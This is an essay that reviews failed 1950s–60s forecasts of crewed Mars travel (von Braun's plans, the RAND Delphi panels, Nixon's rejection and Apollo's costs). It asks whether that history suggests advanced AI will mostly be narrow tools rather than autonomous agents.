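# Failed Mid-Century Forecasts of Crewed Planetary Travel and What They Say About the Form of Advanced AI

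## The argument from failed space forecasts to the form of advanced AI

In the 1950s and 1960s, many engineers, expert panels and government planners expected people to reach Mars before 2000. Some of them worked on the spacecraft of the day. In *From Mercury to Mars*, for example, the NASA engineers Faget and Purser expected the agency's first crewed programmes and space stations to lay "a sound base for manned interplanetary flight". American crews landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, but nobody has gone to Mars or any other planet.

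Automated probes, rather than people, have travelled throughout the solar system and sent back data, at fairly small expense according to an essay on Centauri Dreams, a website about deep-space exploration. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts 582 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket over about sixteen years. Only a handful a year carry people. SpaceX itself was the customer for about half of the launches, mostly to put up its own large constellation of satellites.

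Some people argue from this record that planners who expected every spaceship to carry a crew misjudged what anyone would pay for, and that people who now expect every advanced computer to have a humanlike mind are making the same mistake. Forecasters have long considered space travel and artificial intelligence together. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected predictions from 82 experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Those experts considered both outposts in space and artificial intelligence, according to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020).

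No single text appears to make the whole of this argument. Several writers have made parts of it, for different purposes, and the following is a reconstruction from those parts:

1. Competent people confidently forecast crewed travel to the planets.
2. The forecasts failed mainly because too few people would pay for such travel and because uncrewed machines did the useful work more cheaply. Physics did not forbid it.
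3. Humanlike autonomous AI stands to narrow tools, each built for one kind of job, as crewed ships stood to satellites and probes.
4. So advanced AI will mostly take the form of tools.

Tool AI produces an answer or product on request and leaves decisions and actions to a person. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages.

The word "mostly" in the conclusion allows for exceptions. People still fly to orbit, a few at a time. A defender of the argument can likewise grant that somebody will build a humanlike machine for prestige or out of curiosity, and still claim that such machines will do little of the world's paid work.

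The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which a phrase from Faget and Purser helps to explain. They described NASA's crewed programme as exploration "using man as a sensor, computer, and decision-maker". An astronaut does all three jobs, whereas a probe carries the sensors and the computer and leaves most of the decisions to controllers on the ground. Tool AI divides human work in much the same way, with the machine doing the computing and a person making the decisions. The comparison therefore depends not only on the price of rockets but also on the assumption that buyers of AI, like buyers of space probes, will find it cheaper to divide the job than to hand over the whole job.

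We now know that capable AI is possible. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the company's newest model was excellent at coding and at long stretches of agentic work. As of late 2026, the strongest models can often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. Clark also called the model a "tool", but by the definitions above, a system that works through a long programming job by itself is an agent. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the everyday use of "tool".

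### What could be built and what will be built

A forecast of feasibility is a claim that something could be built by a given date if someone paid for it, whereas a forecast of use is a claim that it will be built, paid for and used by then.

The Planetary Society (1986), which campaigns for space exploration, gives a clear example of a feasibility claim. It reported that American, Western European and Soviet delegates to a meeting in Washington had agreed that people could and should explore Mars. A delegate could hold both opinions and still expect no launch in their lifetime.

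The Boeing 747 is an example of a mistaken forecast of use. In Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), the text of a talk to designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recounts that Boeing meant the 747 as a stopgap. Its best engineers were working on a supersonic airliner, the 2707, which Boeing expected airlines to fly from the 1970s. The 747 would then carry freight, so Boeing gave it a hump to make loading easier. The engineers were right that supersonic flight was feasible. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic faster than sound for 25 years, and American military aircraft flew at three times the speed of sound. But Boeing never delivered a supersonic airliner, and airlines wanted the 747 instead.

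Premise 2 amounts to the claim that the Mars forecasts failed in the way the 2707 did. The politics of the period partly support this. Even before a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in January 1967, neither President Johnson's administration nor Congress backed a long-term lunar base or a crewed flight to Mars, according to *MSSR as MEM (1967-1968)*, a history of NASA's plans for the years after Apollo. The forecast of use was therefore in trouble two and a half years before the first Moon landing, while the engineers' confidence in the machinery was still growing.

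If the forecasts had been wrong about technical feasibility, the lesson for AI would instead be that experts underestimate hard technical problems, so advanced AI may come later than they expect. That lesson would be about timing and would have no bearing on whether the eventual systems will be tools or agents.

### When, in what form, and how widely

When a capability arrives, what form it takes, and how widely people use it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Spaceflight shows that the answer to one does not settle the others. The ability to put a person in orbit arrived in 1961, very early in the space age, but more than sixty years later hardly anyone uses it. Uncrewed satellites arrived a few years earlier and now serve most people on Earth.

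Forecasts about AI can cause the same confusion. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of that outcome at 0.4 percent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. "Transformative" AGI is a much stricter standard, since the systems must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and people must have deployed them at scale by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated the 0.4 percent by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

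"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps. Two concern invention: finding the algorithms (60 percent) and finding a way for the systems to learn faster than people do (40 percent). The probability of both is 24 percent. The other eight cover running costs below $25 an hour (16 percent), cheap robots (60 percent), a vast expansion of chip and power production (46 percent), and the avoidance of war, regulation and other derailments. Including these eight lowers the total from 24 percent to 0.4 percent, a reduction by a factor of sixty, compared with about four for the two invention steps.

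"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" concedes that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and its estimates predate the current generation of models. Its structure is still instructive because the 0.4 percent is the chance that advanced AI will be widely used, not the chance that AI will match human ability. The figure also doesn't settle what form advanced AI will take, since cheap and widespread systems could be tools, agents or a mixture.

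The argument from space draws a conclusion about the form of advanced AI from historical premises about dates and use. The link between them is demand. People who paid for space programmes wanted certain things done, such as relaying telephone calls or photographing Mars, and they got them done in whatever form was cheapest. If buyers of AI behave the same way, AI will take whatever form does what they want most cheaply. That could be true whether the most capable systems arrive in thirty years or already exist.

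### Who has argued what

The British science-fiction writer Charlie Stross clearly stated the economic half of the case in a 2007 essay, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. He could see no economically viable activity on the horizon that would require people to settle on a planet or an asteroid. He observed that when people want resources from a hostile place, they build something like an oil platform, where crews work a long shift and then go home, rather than moving there with their families. This gives premise 2 only partial support, because Stross was arguing against settlement, which is much more ambitious than an expedition. A government might pay for one visit to Mars for reasons unrelated to making a living there.

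Cegłowski's talk comes nearest to the whole argument, because he moved explicitly from aerospace to computing. He gave three reasons why aircraft stopped getting faster. Each gain in speed cost more than the last. The public would not put up with side effects such as sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. And existing aircraft were good enough, since very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He expected computing to level off in the same way, and predicted that the Internet of 2060 would be recognisably like that of 2014.

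He dismissed superintelligent machines on different grounds, however, arguing that researchers could barely simulate a worm with 302 neurons and that progress in AI was slow and linear. Those are claims about feasibility, and later events have contradicted the claim about slow progress. His point about "good enough" is the part of the talk that still holds, but he did not apply it to the choice between tools and agents.

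Stross also made the AI half of the argument, in a separate 2011 essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*. (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that human affairs change beyond recognition.) He argued that human intelligence evolved to help primates survive, and that much of what comes with it is of little use to people who want a machine to do work. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the essay in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, including the remark that we clearly want machines for human-like tasks, but that whether we want them "conscious and volitional" is a separate question.

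Ramez Naam, another science-fiction writer, developed the point in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post that first appeared on Stross's blog. He had no doubt that a sentient machine is possible, but he saw "a huge lack of incentive" to build one. He doubted that anyone would buy a self-driving car that has opinions, refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods or asks for a raise. The research might take decades, with no limit on its cost and no obvious product at the end. A sceptical legislator could have raised much the same objection to a Mars expedition.

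Yet Naam also expected plenty of demand for an artificial secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people on its owner's behalf. His argument against machines with a will of their own therefore does not apply to AI agents like this one, which act for their owners.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion from a theory of intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge specific to its own problems. He returned to the subject in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. There he asked why anyone would copy human intelligence, any more than an engineer would copy the fragile human body. He suggested building the best possible vehicle, translator or dishwasher-emptier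 without worrying about whether the vehicle could also mind a baby. He expected no AGI, "just better and better gadgets".

Aaronson agreed that future AI would depart from the human model wherever that was convenient, as aeroplanes depart from birds, but he denied that this discredited the idea of general intelligence. He argued that the idea makes sense because a simulated Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original would count as superintelligent by almost anyone's standard. Whether superintelligence can be built another way is an engineering question. Pinker's list also supports the argument less than it first appears to. An autonomous vehicle is narrow but acts by itself, so a world full of such gadgets would be full of specialised agents.

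Others have approached this conclusion indirectly. A Slate essay republished by The Wire Science treats humanlike AI as a "moonshot" and recommends small, useful applications instead, because successful technologies usually start in a niche, as transistors did in hearing aids. Its account of what AI cannot do is out of date, and a technology that starts in a niche may well spread far beyond it. Brooks expects people to stay "in the loop" of AI applications for many decades, and compares this to aviation, where most aircraft still carry a pilot. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal* (2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as their common aim, but it does not predict what companies will build.

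In *AGI and Superintelligence vs. Humans on Mars* (2020), on the blog New Savanna, Bill Benzon compared AGI directly with a crewed Mars mission and thought them unlike. He pointed out that engineers can check a proposed Mars mission against known mechanics, chemistry and medicine, and against years of experience in orbit. He knew of no comparable framework for judging a proposal to build a general intelligence. If that was right in 2020, then premise 2 had no counterpart for AI at the time. Critics of a Mars expedition could at least argue over a cost estimate, but nobody could say what a general intelligence would cost or whether customers would refuse to pay for it.

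## What was predicted about crewed planetary travel between 1952 and 1969

Some of the forecasts behind premise 1 were designs for getting people to Mars, with no claim that anyone would go. Others gave dates, and the forecasters ranged from nearly certain to barely committed.

### Von Braun's fleet

Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 missile and was by then building rockets for the US Army, published *The Mars Project* in German in 1952 and in English a year later. The book was a design study for an expedition of 70 people in ten ships. Ferry rockets would make 950 flights to carry the parts and propellant into Earth orbit, where crews would assemble the ships. The voyage out would take about 260 days. The explorers would then wait more than a year for the planets to line up for the return, and would get home more than two and a half years after leaving. Von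 Braun chose propellants that chemists already knew how to make because he wanted to show that the journey needed a great deal of hardware but no scientific breakthrough.

Von Braun's landing plan relied on gliders, which needed enough Martian air to hold them up. A first party would land on a polar ice cap in a winged craft on skis, drive some 6,500 kilometres to the equator and clear a runway for two more gliders. Astronomers of the time put the surface air pressure at about 85 millibars, or 8 percent of the pressure at sea level on Earth. When NASA's Mariner 4 probe flew past Mars in July 1965, its radio signals showed that the true figure was below 1 percent, too little to hold up the gliders at any safe landing speed. The thin air made a landing harder but not impossible, and later designers relied on heat shields and braking rockets instead.

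Von Braun was much more cautious in predicting when people would go to Mars than in designing the expedition. In *Collier's* magazine in April 1954, he wrote that people would surely go to Mars, but that they would not be ready for a century or more. That would put the first expedition in 2054 at the earliest, so it is a mistake to treat his design from the early 1950s as a failed prediction.

### The science panel of 1960 and Clarke's chart

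In December 1960, four months before anyone had flown in space, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers, led by the chemist Donald Hornig, reported on the cost and purpose of crewed spaceflight. The panel concluded that science alone could not at that time justify sending people, although it granted that the dream of going in person supplied much of the drive behind space research. It estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of the cost of flying people around it. The panel doubted that the scientific results would be worth the price, but it did not say that crewed flight was impossible. This doubt, raised more than eight years before the first Moon landing, is close to premise 2 of the argument.

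NASA's 1959 long-range plan scheduled a crewed Moon landing for after 1970. President Kennedy's decision in May 1961 brought it forward. NASA's planners had been too pessimistic about the Moon because they did not foresee how much the government would spend.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British writer Arthur C. Clarke included a chart of future achievements with approximate dates. It placed a lunar landing and translating machines around 1970, planetary landings around 1980, artificial intelligence around 1990, colonies on the planets around 2000 and machine intelligence greater than a human being's around 2080. Clarke told readers not to take the chart too seriously and described the book as an attempt to mark out the limits within which possible futures must lie, so the chart is a loose forecast of what would be feasible. The 1980 entry is hard to score because it did not mention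 a crew, and uncrewed Soviet and American spacecraft had landed on both Venus and Mars by 1976. However, its position between a Moon landing and planetary colonies suggests that Clarke meant crewed landings.

### How RAND questioned its experts

The RAND study of 1963–64 matters most here because Gordon and Helmer asked about spaceships and thinking machines at the same time and by the same method, called Delphi. Experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's replies without names, and then answer again. Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method* that Delphi's inventors wanted to keep forceful talkers and fear of losing face from deciding the outcome.

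RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven were its consultants. The respondents were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, nine social scientists, five writers, four operations analysts and one military officer. Isaac Asimov took part, as did William Pickering, the head of the laboratory that built NASA's planetary probes. Clarke also took part, so his chart and the RAND results are not independent evidence.

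The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer use the science panel to show how the rounds worked:

1. Members proposed developments that the world needed and could achieve within fifty years.
2. They estimated how likely each development was in successive periods. From these estimates the researchers worked out the year by which each person thought the chance had reached 50 percent.
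3. The researchers announced where the panel agreed, and asked people whose dates lay far from the rest for their reasons.
4. They passed on the reasons of the minority and asked for dates once more.

For each event, they reported the median year, with half the answers earlier and half later, and two quartiles, which bounded the middle half of the answers.

The space panel was small, returning 18 questionnaires in the first round and 10, 15 and 18 in the next three. The participation rates in the appendix imply that 29 people took part at some point, of whom only six answered all four rounds and 13 answered just one. Gordon and Helmer listed this turnover first among the experiment's faults and warned readers not to place too much trust in any of the predictions.

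### What the space panel expected

The space panel agreed closely on events less than about fifteen years away. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The panel was partly reporting existing plans, and it forecast well where governments were already paying for them. The chart lists events by median date, with the crewed Moon landing between a global system of communication satellites (1968) and crewed inspection of satellites in orbit (1970). Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

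The later events had no such funding. The researchers' summary of the world of 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flybys of Mars and Venus. For 2000, they add a crewed landing on Mars, uncrewed permanent research stations there, and factories on the Moon making rocket propellant. The Mars landing is missing from the 1984 summary and comes just before the propellant factories, whose median date is 1990, so its own median lies between about 1984 and 1990.

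The chart places a crewed landing on Mars (number 24) just ahead of uncrewed probes leaving the solar system (number 25), though neighbouring events may share a date. The order looks absurd today, since NASA launched Pioneer 10, the first craft sent on a path out of the solar system, in March 1972. But the question about probes was a poor one. The researchers noted during the study that answers to it varied widely, possibly because people understood it differently. A probe might "leave" when it passes the outermost planet, as Pioneer 10 did in 1983, or when it reaches interstellar space, as Voyager 1 did in 2012.

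The forecast for Pluto is a better sign that people then took it for granted that planetary travel would be crewed. The panel expected a flyby of Pluto to come after a permanent base on Mars and a crewed landing on Jupiter's moons. In their sketch of the year 2100, Gordon and Helmer assumed that the ships passing Pluto would carry people. NASA's uncrewed New Horizons probe flew past Pluto in 2015.

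A median date means only even odds, so the researchers also asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they would be 90 percent confident. On average, that year was 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. The median for Mars, between 1984 and 1990, was 20 to 26 years away in 1964. If Mars followed the usual pattern, the 90 percent year was 36 to 47 years away, or roughly 2000 to 2011. The panel would then have thought a landing before 2000 clearly more likely than not, but with somewhat less than 90 percent confidence.

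That caution did not reach the public. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* reported that 82 scientists agreed that people would land on Mars by 2000. But no more than 18 people had answered any one of the space questionnaires, and some of them expected the landing much later than the median.

It is harder to tell whether the panel was forecasting feasibility or use. The item reads "Manned landing on Mars and return", with no mention of who would pay. Gordon and Helmer were more careful with the weapons panel, which they asked for dates under current policy, then under a crash programme, and finally allowing for the chance of a crash programme. A few of the final dates were later than even those under current policy. The researchers' explanation was that panellists had at first silently assumed a decision to go ahead with the weapon. The space panel could easily have made the same assumption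 about Mars, and nobody asked them the question that would have exposed it.

A minority of the space panel thought there would be no propellant factories on the Moon for at least fifty years, because carrying the machinery there would be far too expensive. Decades later, Gordon used the date of a Mars landing as the worked example in his guide to the method. He imagined an expert who predicted a late date on the grounds that robot landers could do everything people could, which left little reason to pay for a crew.

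### What the automation panel expected

Twenty-six people took part in the automation panel at some point. They expected machines to translate with correct grammar in the second half of the 1970s, and managers and national planners to use automatic decision-making widely by 1979 (quartiles 1977 and 1997). They expected robots to collect refuse, inspect sewers and do housework between 1979 and 1990. Almost all of them thought automation would cause serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval.

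The item about a "high-IQ" machine changed between rounds. The panel first considered computers "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the replies were "never". Gordon and Helmer then changed the item to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median fell to 1995 (quartiles 1985 and 2025). In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, and the median fell again to 1990 (quartiles 1984 and 2000). Panel members may have found the narrower claim easier to believe, but Gordon and Helmer could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the feedback.

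One idea that surprised the two researchers was the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. The science panel had considered eight possible changes in how scientists work and strongly agreed that four were both desirable and likely, but computers as colleagues was not one of the four.

The table scores a selection from both panels. Any range under "median" comes from the event's place in the chart.

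| Panel and forecast | Median | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space: global communication satellites | 1968 | Global coverage began in 1969 | Right |
| Space: crewed Moon landing | 1968–1970 | Apollo 11 landed in 1969 | Right |
| Space: crewed flybys of Mars and Venus | By 1984 | Nobody has flown one | Wrong |
| Space: permanent Moon base | By 1984 | Nobody has built one | Wrong |
| Space: crewed Mars landing | 1984–1990 | Nobody has gone | Wrong |
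| Space: probes out of the solar system | 1984–1990 | Pioneer 10 left Earth in 1972 and passed Neptune's orbit in 1983; Voyager 1 reached interstellar space in 2012 | Early or late, depending on the definition |
| Automation: translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Fluent translation became common in the mid-2010s | About 40 years late |
| Automation: automatic management decisions | 1979 | Common in lending, pricing and stock control, but not in national planning | Partly right |
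| Automation: household and service robots | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners spread after 2002; general household robots remain rare | Mostly wrong |
| Automation: machine with an IQ score above 150 | 1990 | No machine could do this in 2000; AI models began to take such tests successfully in the 2020s | Decades late |

The space panel was accurate as far as Apollo and wrong about every crewed project beyond it, while much of what the automation panel expected did arrive, but decades late. Gordon counts automated translation among the forecasts that were on target and the Mars landing among the "big misses". In 2020, RAND also listed translation as a success and did not mention Mars. Both Gordon and RAND disregard the dates. A crew that landed on Mars in the late 2020s would be about as late as the translating machine was, so a delay of this length does not by itself show that nobody will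 ever want what was forecast.

### Growing certainty in 1967

Helmer soon became more confident than his panel had been. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) sorted developments for the year 2000 into three grades of likelihood. He rated a permanent colony on the Moon "virtually certain" and added that people would "almost certainly" have landed on Mars. He placed highly intelligent machines that would collaborate with scientists and engineers one grade lower, as "very probable", and a permanent base on Mars in the third grade, among things with a good chance.

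This forecast of use has hardly any hedging and is the best example of premise 1. It also ranks the two technologies in the wrong order. Neither forecast had come true by 2000, but mathematicians now use AI systems to help prove major theorems, while no one has been to Mars.

In the same year, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving counts among the most famous works of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century, and later researchers have scored the whole list. One entry combined permanent crewed satellites, bases on the Moon and interplanetary travel. Like Helmer, Kahn and Wiener were more confident about crews in space than about intelligent machines, and they put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of less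 likely possibilities.

Other forecasters were already asking what such dates meant. In October 1967 a group of them met at Alamogordo, New Mexico, and Martino and Oberbeck's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967) records the discussion. A Colonel Davis, from the US Air Force, had taken the RAND panel's space events up to 1984 and fitted them to a logistic curve, which climbs slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off:

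G(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−π(t − m) / (s√3)))

G is the technology's level as a share of its maximum, and t is the number of years since 1960. The midpoint m was 15.75 years, or late 1975, and the standard deviation s, which sets how gradual the climb is, was 8.43 years. The fit was reasonably good, and Davis thought it might show a law of technological growth.

A government statistician, Denis Johnston, objected that population forecasters had done poorly with such curves because they need a ceiling and nobody knows where it is. Davis replied that the panel's own estimates supplied one. But that meant the curve could not independently check those estimates. Norman Dalkey, who had helped develop Delphi at RAND, pointed out that the curve might describe the growth of technology or merely "the psychology of the experts".

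Marvin Cetron, who worked on planning for the US Navy, came closest to distinguishing feasibility from use. He said that such forecasts show what is possible, and that what happens depends on the resources people put in. One admiral had said to Cetron that he could make the forecasts come true by controlling the money. This fits the RAND results well, since the panel's dates held while the government was paying for the Moon, and nobody in a similar position had promised to pay for Mars.

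Some NASA planners did aim for a crewed planetary flight. According to *A Robotic and Piloted Planetary Exploration Program for the 1970s* (2022), a planning group in the agency's crewed-flight office hoped for major funding from the 1969 budget year. Its first crew would leave in late 1975, fly past Mars and bring back a sample. In February 1967, however, the president's science advisers disparaged crewed flybys and urged NASA to send robotic craft throughout the solar system instead. Congress's cuts to the 1968 budget threatened to end robotic exploration altogether.

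### NASA's plan of 1969

On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, von Braun, now the director of a NASA centre, presented a new plan for a crewed Mars mission to the Space Task Group. This committee, under Vice President Spiro Agnew, was to advise President Nixon on what should follow Apollo. Two ships with nuclear engines, carrying six people each, would leave Earth orbit on 12 November 1981, reach Mars in August 1982 and return a year later. The positions of the planets determined the exact departure date. The timetable held only if the government began paying for the mission soon. Over fifteen years, von Braun had shortened his forecast from a century or more to twelve years.

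The committee was more guarded. In the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), it concluded that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars "within 15 years", that is, by 1984. It was confident that a landing was feasible, but it only recommended that the country adopt a crewed Mars mission before the end of the century as a long-range goal. It declined to give the mission priority over everything else and left the date to later decisions. Its options included landings in 1983 and 1986, as well as one with no fixed date.

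Time described the agency's nearer plans in the same year. A space station would stay in orbit for at least ten years, with new crews every six months. Two Pioneer probes would leave for Jupiter in 1972. In 1973, another probe would leave for Mercury by way of Venus, and two landers would leave for Mars. NASA had launched all the probes and landers by 1975, but rotating crews that included Americans did not begin to occupy a space station continuously until 2000. Even in these near-term plans, the uncrewed missions kept much closer to schedule than the crewed station.

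Few of the government's outside advisers wanted to commit to Mars. In January 1969 a task force under the physicist Charles Townes told President-elect Nixon that a large majority of its members opposed any present commitment to a crewed planetary mission. They wanted more money for planetary probes. Members of the Space Task Group also reported growing public criticism of the cost of crewed flight. They said that scientists were especially vocal and that the doubts centred on Mars. They expected much of the criticism to fade if flights became cheaper and did more for science.

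Nixon rejected the Mars plan. The committee had already noted that public frustration at Soviet successes in space, which had helped win support for the Moon landing in 1961, was gone by 1969. Without it, a president might feel free to reject the plan.

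## Why no crew has gone to Mars

Nixon turned down the 1969 plan within six months of receiving it, and nobody since has paid for a crewed flight to Mars. People usually give one of four explanations:

- Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, and winning it ended the political demand for such projects.
- A Mars expedition would have cost more than anyone thought it was worth.
- Engines, life support, radiation and landing were harder problems than the planners assumed.
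- The Space Shuttle and a space station used up the money.

Premise 2 of the argument holds only if the race or the price was the main cause, since only those two concern what people would pay for. If the Shuttle was the main cause, the lesson would be about how agencies plan.

### The decision, 1966 to 1972

*Lessons from the Past*, by the space historian John Logsdon (2014), traces the refusal back to President Johnson. Between 1966 and 1968 Johnson approved none of NASA's proposals for the years after Apollo and left the question to his successor. Nixon took office in January 1969 and set up the Space Task Group. He enjoyed the acclaim for Apollo 11 that July, but by December, after a second landing, he was questioning whether six more lunar flights were necessary.

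In January 1970 Nixon met NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, to explain why he was rejecting the group's programme. He told Paine that, judging by the polls and the people he talked to, "the mood of the people was for cuts in space". In a statement that March, Nixon said that space would no longer be a special national priority and that NASA would have to compete for money with every other civilian programme. Logsdon calls these two rules the Nixon space doctrine. While his staff were drafting the statement, Nixon worried about seeming to take money from social programmes to pay for spectacles in space.

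NASA soon suspended production of the Saturn V, the only rocket that could send people to the Moon, and cancelled two Apollo missions to save money for later projects. By mid-1971 Nixon was urging his staff to find a way to cancel the last two remaining missions as well, but both flew.

In October 1970 George Low, then running NASA, argued that a reusable shuttle would keep astronauts flying "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". A year later Alexander Flax, who chaired a panel of presidential science advisers, reported that most of its members doubted the project could succeed without a national commitment like the one that had sustained Apollo. Nixon approved the Shuttle anyway on 5 January 1972. That December, as the last Apollo crew left the Moon, he said people might not walk there again that century.

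### A race with no second lap

If winning the race ended the demand, support should have fallen as victory became likely, no matter how well the machinery worked, and should return when a new rival appears.

In May 1961, polls showed that most Americans opposed spending what a Moon landing would cost, but Logsdon writes that Kennedy gave them little weight because his reasons were geopolitical. Nixon had no such reasons for sending a crew to Mars. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972, and no Soviet crew was preparing to leave for Mars. Clay Thomas Whitehead, the White House aide who followed space most closely, said that neither NASA nor anyone else ever gave the White House a "compelling reason to push space".

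NASA's funding began to fall well before the first Moon landing. In 1966 the agency received nearly 4.4 percent of all federal spending. Logsdon prefers to compare its budget with the non-defence money that Congress votes on each year, because pensions and other entitlements have greatly enlarged total federal spending since then. By that measure, NASA's share was 19 percent in 1966, just over 8 percent when Nixon took office and about 6 percent in mid-1973. In most years since, it has been between 3 and 6 percent.

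The workforce grew and shrank with NASA's funding. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964, according to Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Its contractors employed about 377,000 people at the peak in 1965 and had cut that number by more than a third before Apollo 11 flew.

Some of this decline would have happened anyway. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that spending on a space project normally peaks before the flights begin, because designing and testing the hardware costs more per year than flying it. But an agency that expected to go on to Mars would have started work on the next ships by 1967 or 1968, and Johnson had approved no such project. The demand had only ever been for beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, and the government had already committed most of what that required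 by the mid-1960s, years before Armstrong landed.

### What Apollo cost and what Mars would have cost

Published cost figures for Apollo range from under $20 billion to well over $300 billion. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, reviewed NASA's budget submissions to Congress to find out why.

Estimates of Apollo's cost differ partly because they include different things. Spacecraft, rockets and operations cost $20.6 billion in the dollars of the time. Adding the launch sites, space centres, salaries and tracking network brings the total to $25.8 billion, which is within 1.6 percent of the figure NASA reported to Congress in 1973. Dreier would also count the two-person Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised docking, and the robotic probes that surveyed the Moon.

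The other reason is the choice of inflation index. The consumer price index tracks the prices of what households buy. Dreier uses NASA's own index, which tracks the costs of aerospace projects, and these have risen faster. Apollo's $25.8 billion becomes $309 billion in 2025 dollars by NASA's index and roughly $255 billion by the consumer price index.

The inflation-adjusted total also depends on when the government spent each dollar, because consumer prices rose by almost half between 1961 and 1973. At 2025 consumer prices, the whole sum comes to about $190 billion if treated as 1973 dollars and about $280 billion if treated as 1961 dollars. Dreier therefore adjusts the spending year by year.

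| Programme and scope | Original figure | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, direct costs, 1960–1973 | $20.6 billion, then-year dollars | $249 billion |
| Apollo with facilities, salaries and overhead | $25.8 billion, then-year dollars | $309 billion |
| Apollo with Gemini and robotic lunar probes | $28 billion, then-year dollars | $338 billion |
| Apollo up to the first landing | – | About $290 billion |
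| Artemis from 2017 to a landing in 2028 (projected) | – | About $105 billion |
| 1989 initiative: Moon base and Mars outpost, 1991–2025 | Up to $541 billion, 1991 dollars | About $1.3 trillion, by consumer prices |

The Mars plans of 1969 would have required more money per year than Apollo. The Space Task Group's most expensive option would have raised NASA's budget to between $8 billion and $10 billion a year. The agency was then getting less than $4 billion, and its peak annual spending, adjusted for inflation, had been below $8 billion. At 2025 consumer prices, the proposed budget would be about $70 billion to $90 billion a year, roughly three times NASA's current budget.

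If price was the obstacle, governments should keep refusing as long as the estimates stay high, and the next serious attempt fit that pattern. On 20 July 1989, twenty years after the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed going back to the Moon to stay and then on to Mars. NASA studied how to do this for ninety days, and its cost estimates ran as high as $541 billion in 1991 dollars, spread over 35 years and including a 55 percent reserve for unexpected costs. More than half of that was for the Moon base, and the Mars part came to about $233 billion. Newspapers and members of Congress mostly heard a single figure of $400 billion or $500 billion, and in 1990 Congress cut nearly all the money Bush had requested to begin.

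In 1990, a review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine asked for less, recommending real growth of about 10 percent a year. That would have given NASA nearly $40 billion in 2000, in that year's dollars, but Logsdon gives the actual budget as $13.6 billion. In 2009, a second Augustine review said that meaningful human exploration would take up to $3 billion a year more than NASA was getting.

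No cheaper plans were funded either. In 1990 the engineers Robert Zubrin and David Baker proposed flying straight to Mars, without a Moon base or a shipyard in orbit, and making the propellant for the return journey from Martian air. NASA's cost estimators later put a version of this plan at about $55 billion. Estimates for unbuilt spacecraft are often too low, although the science panel of 1960 had, if anything, overestimated the cost of reaching the Moon. Even at double the estimate, the plan would have cost about as much as Apollo after adjusting for inflation, but no president asked Congress to fund it.

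The United States could afford Mars in the sense that it could afford Apollo. It spent roughly $200 billion, in 2010 dollars, on the Shuttle over four decades. But no president thought the benefit of going to Mars justified spending a large sum within a few years. The race and the price are parts of the same explanation, because Apollo was just as expensive for its scientific results, and the government paid for it to win the space race. Logsdon writes that Nixon may have been wrong to treat space as one programme among many, but that he may also have read the public's preferences correctly.

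### Radiation, landing and engines

The history does not fit a technical explanation. No government began a Mars programme and then ran into trouble, and advisers did not say at the time that a landing was impossible. The Space Task Group said that NASA could land people on Mars within fifteen years, and Logsdon's account of the White House discussions centres on money, polls and priorities.

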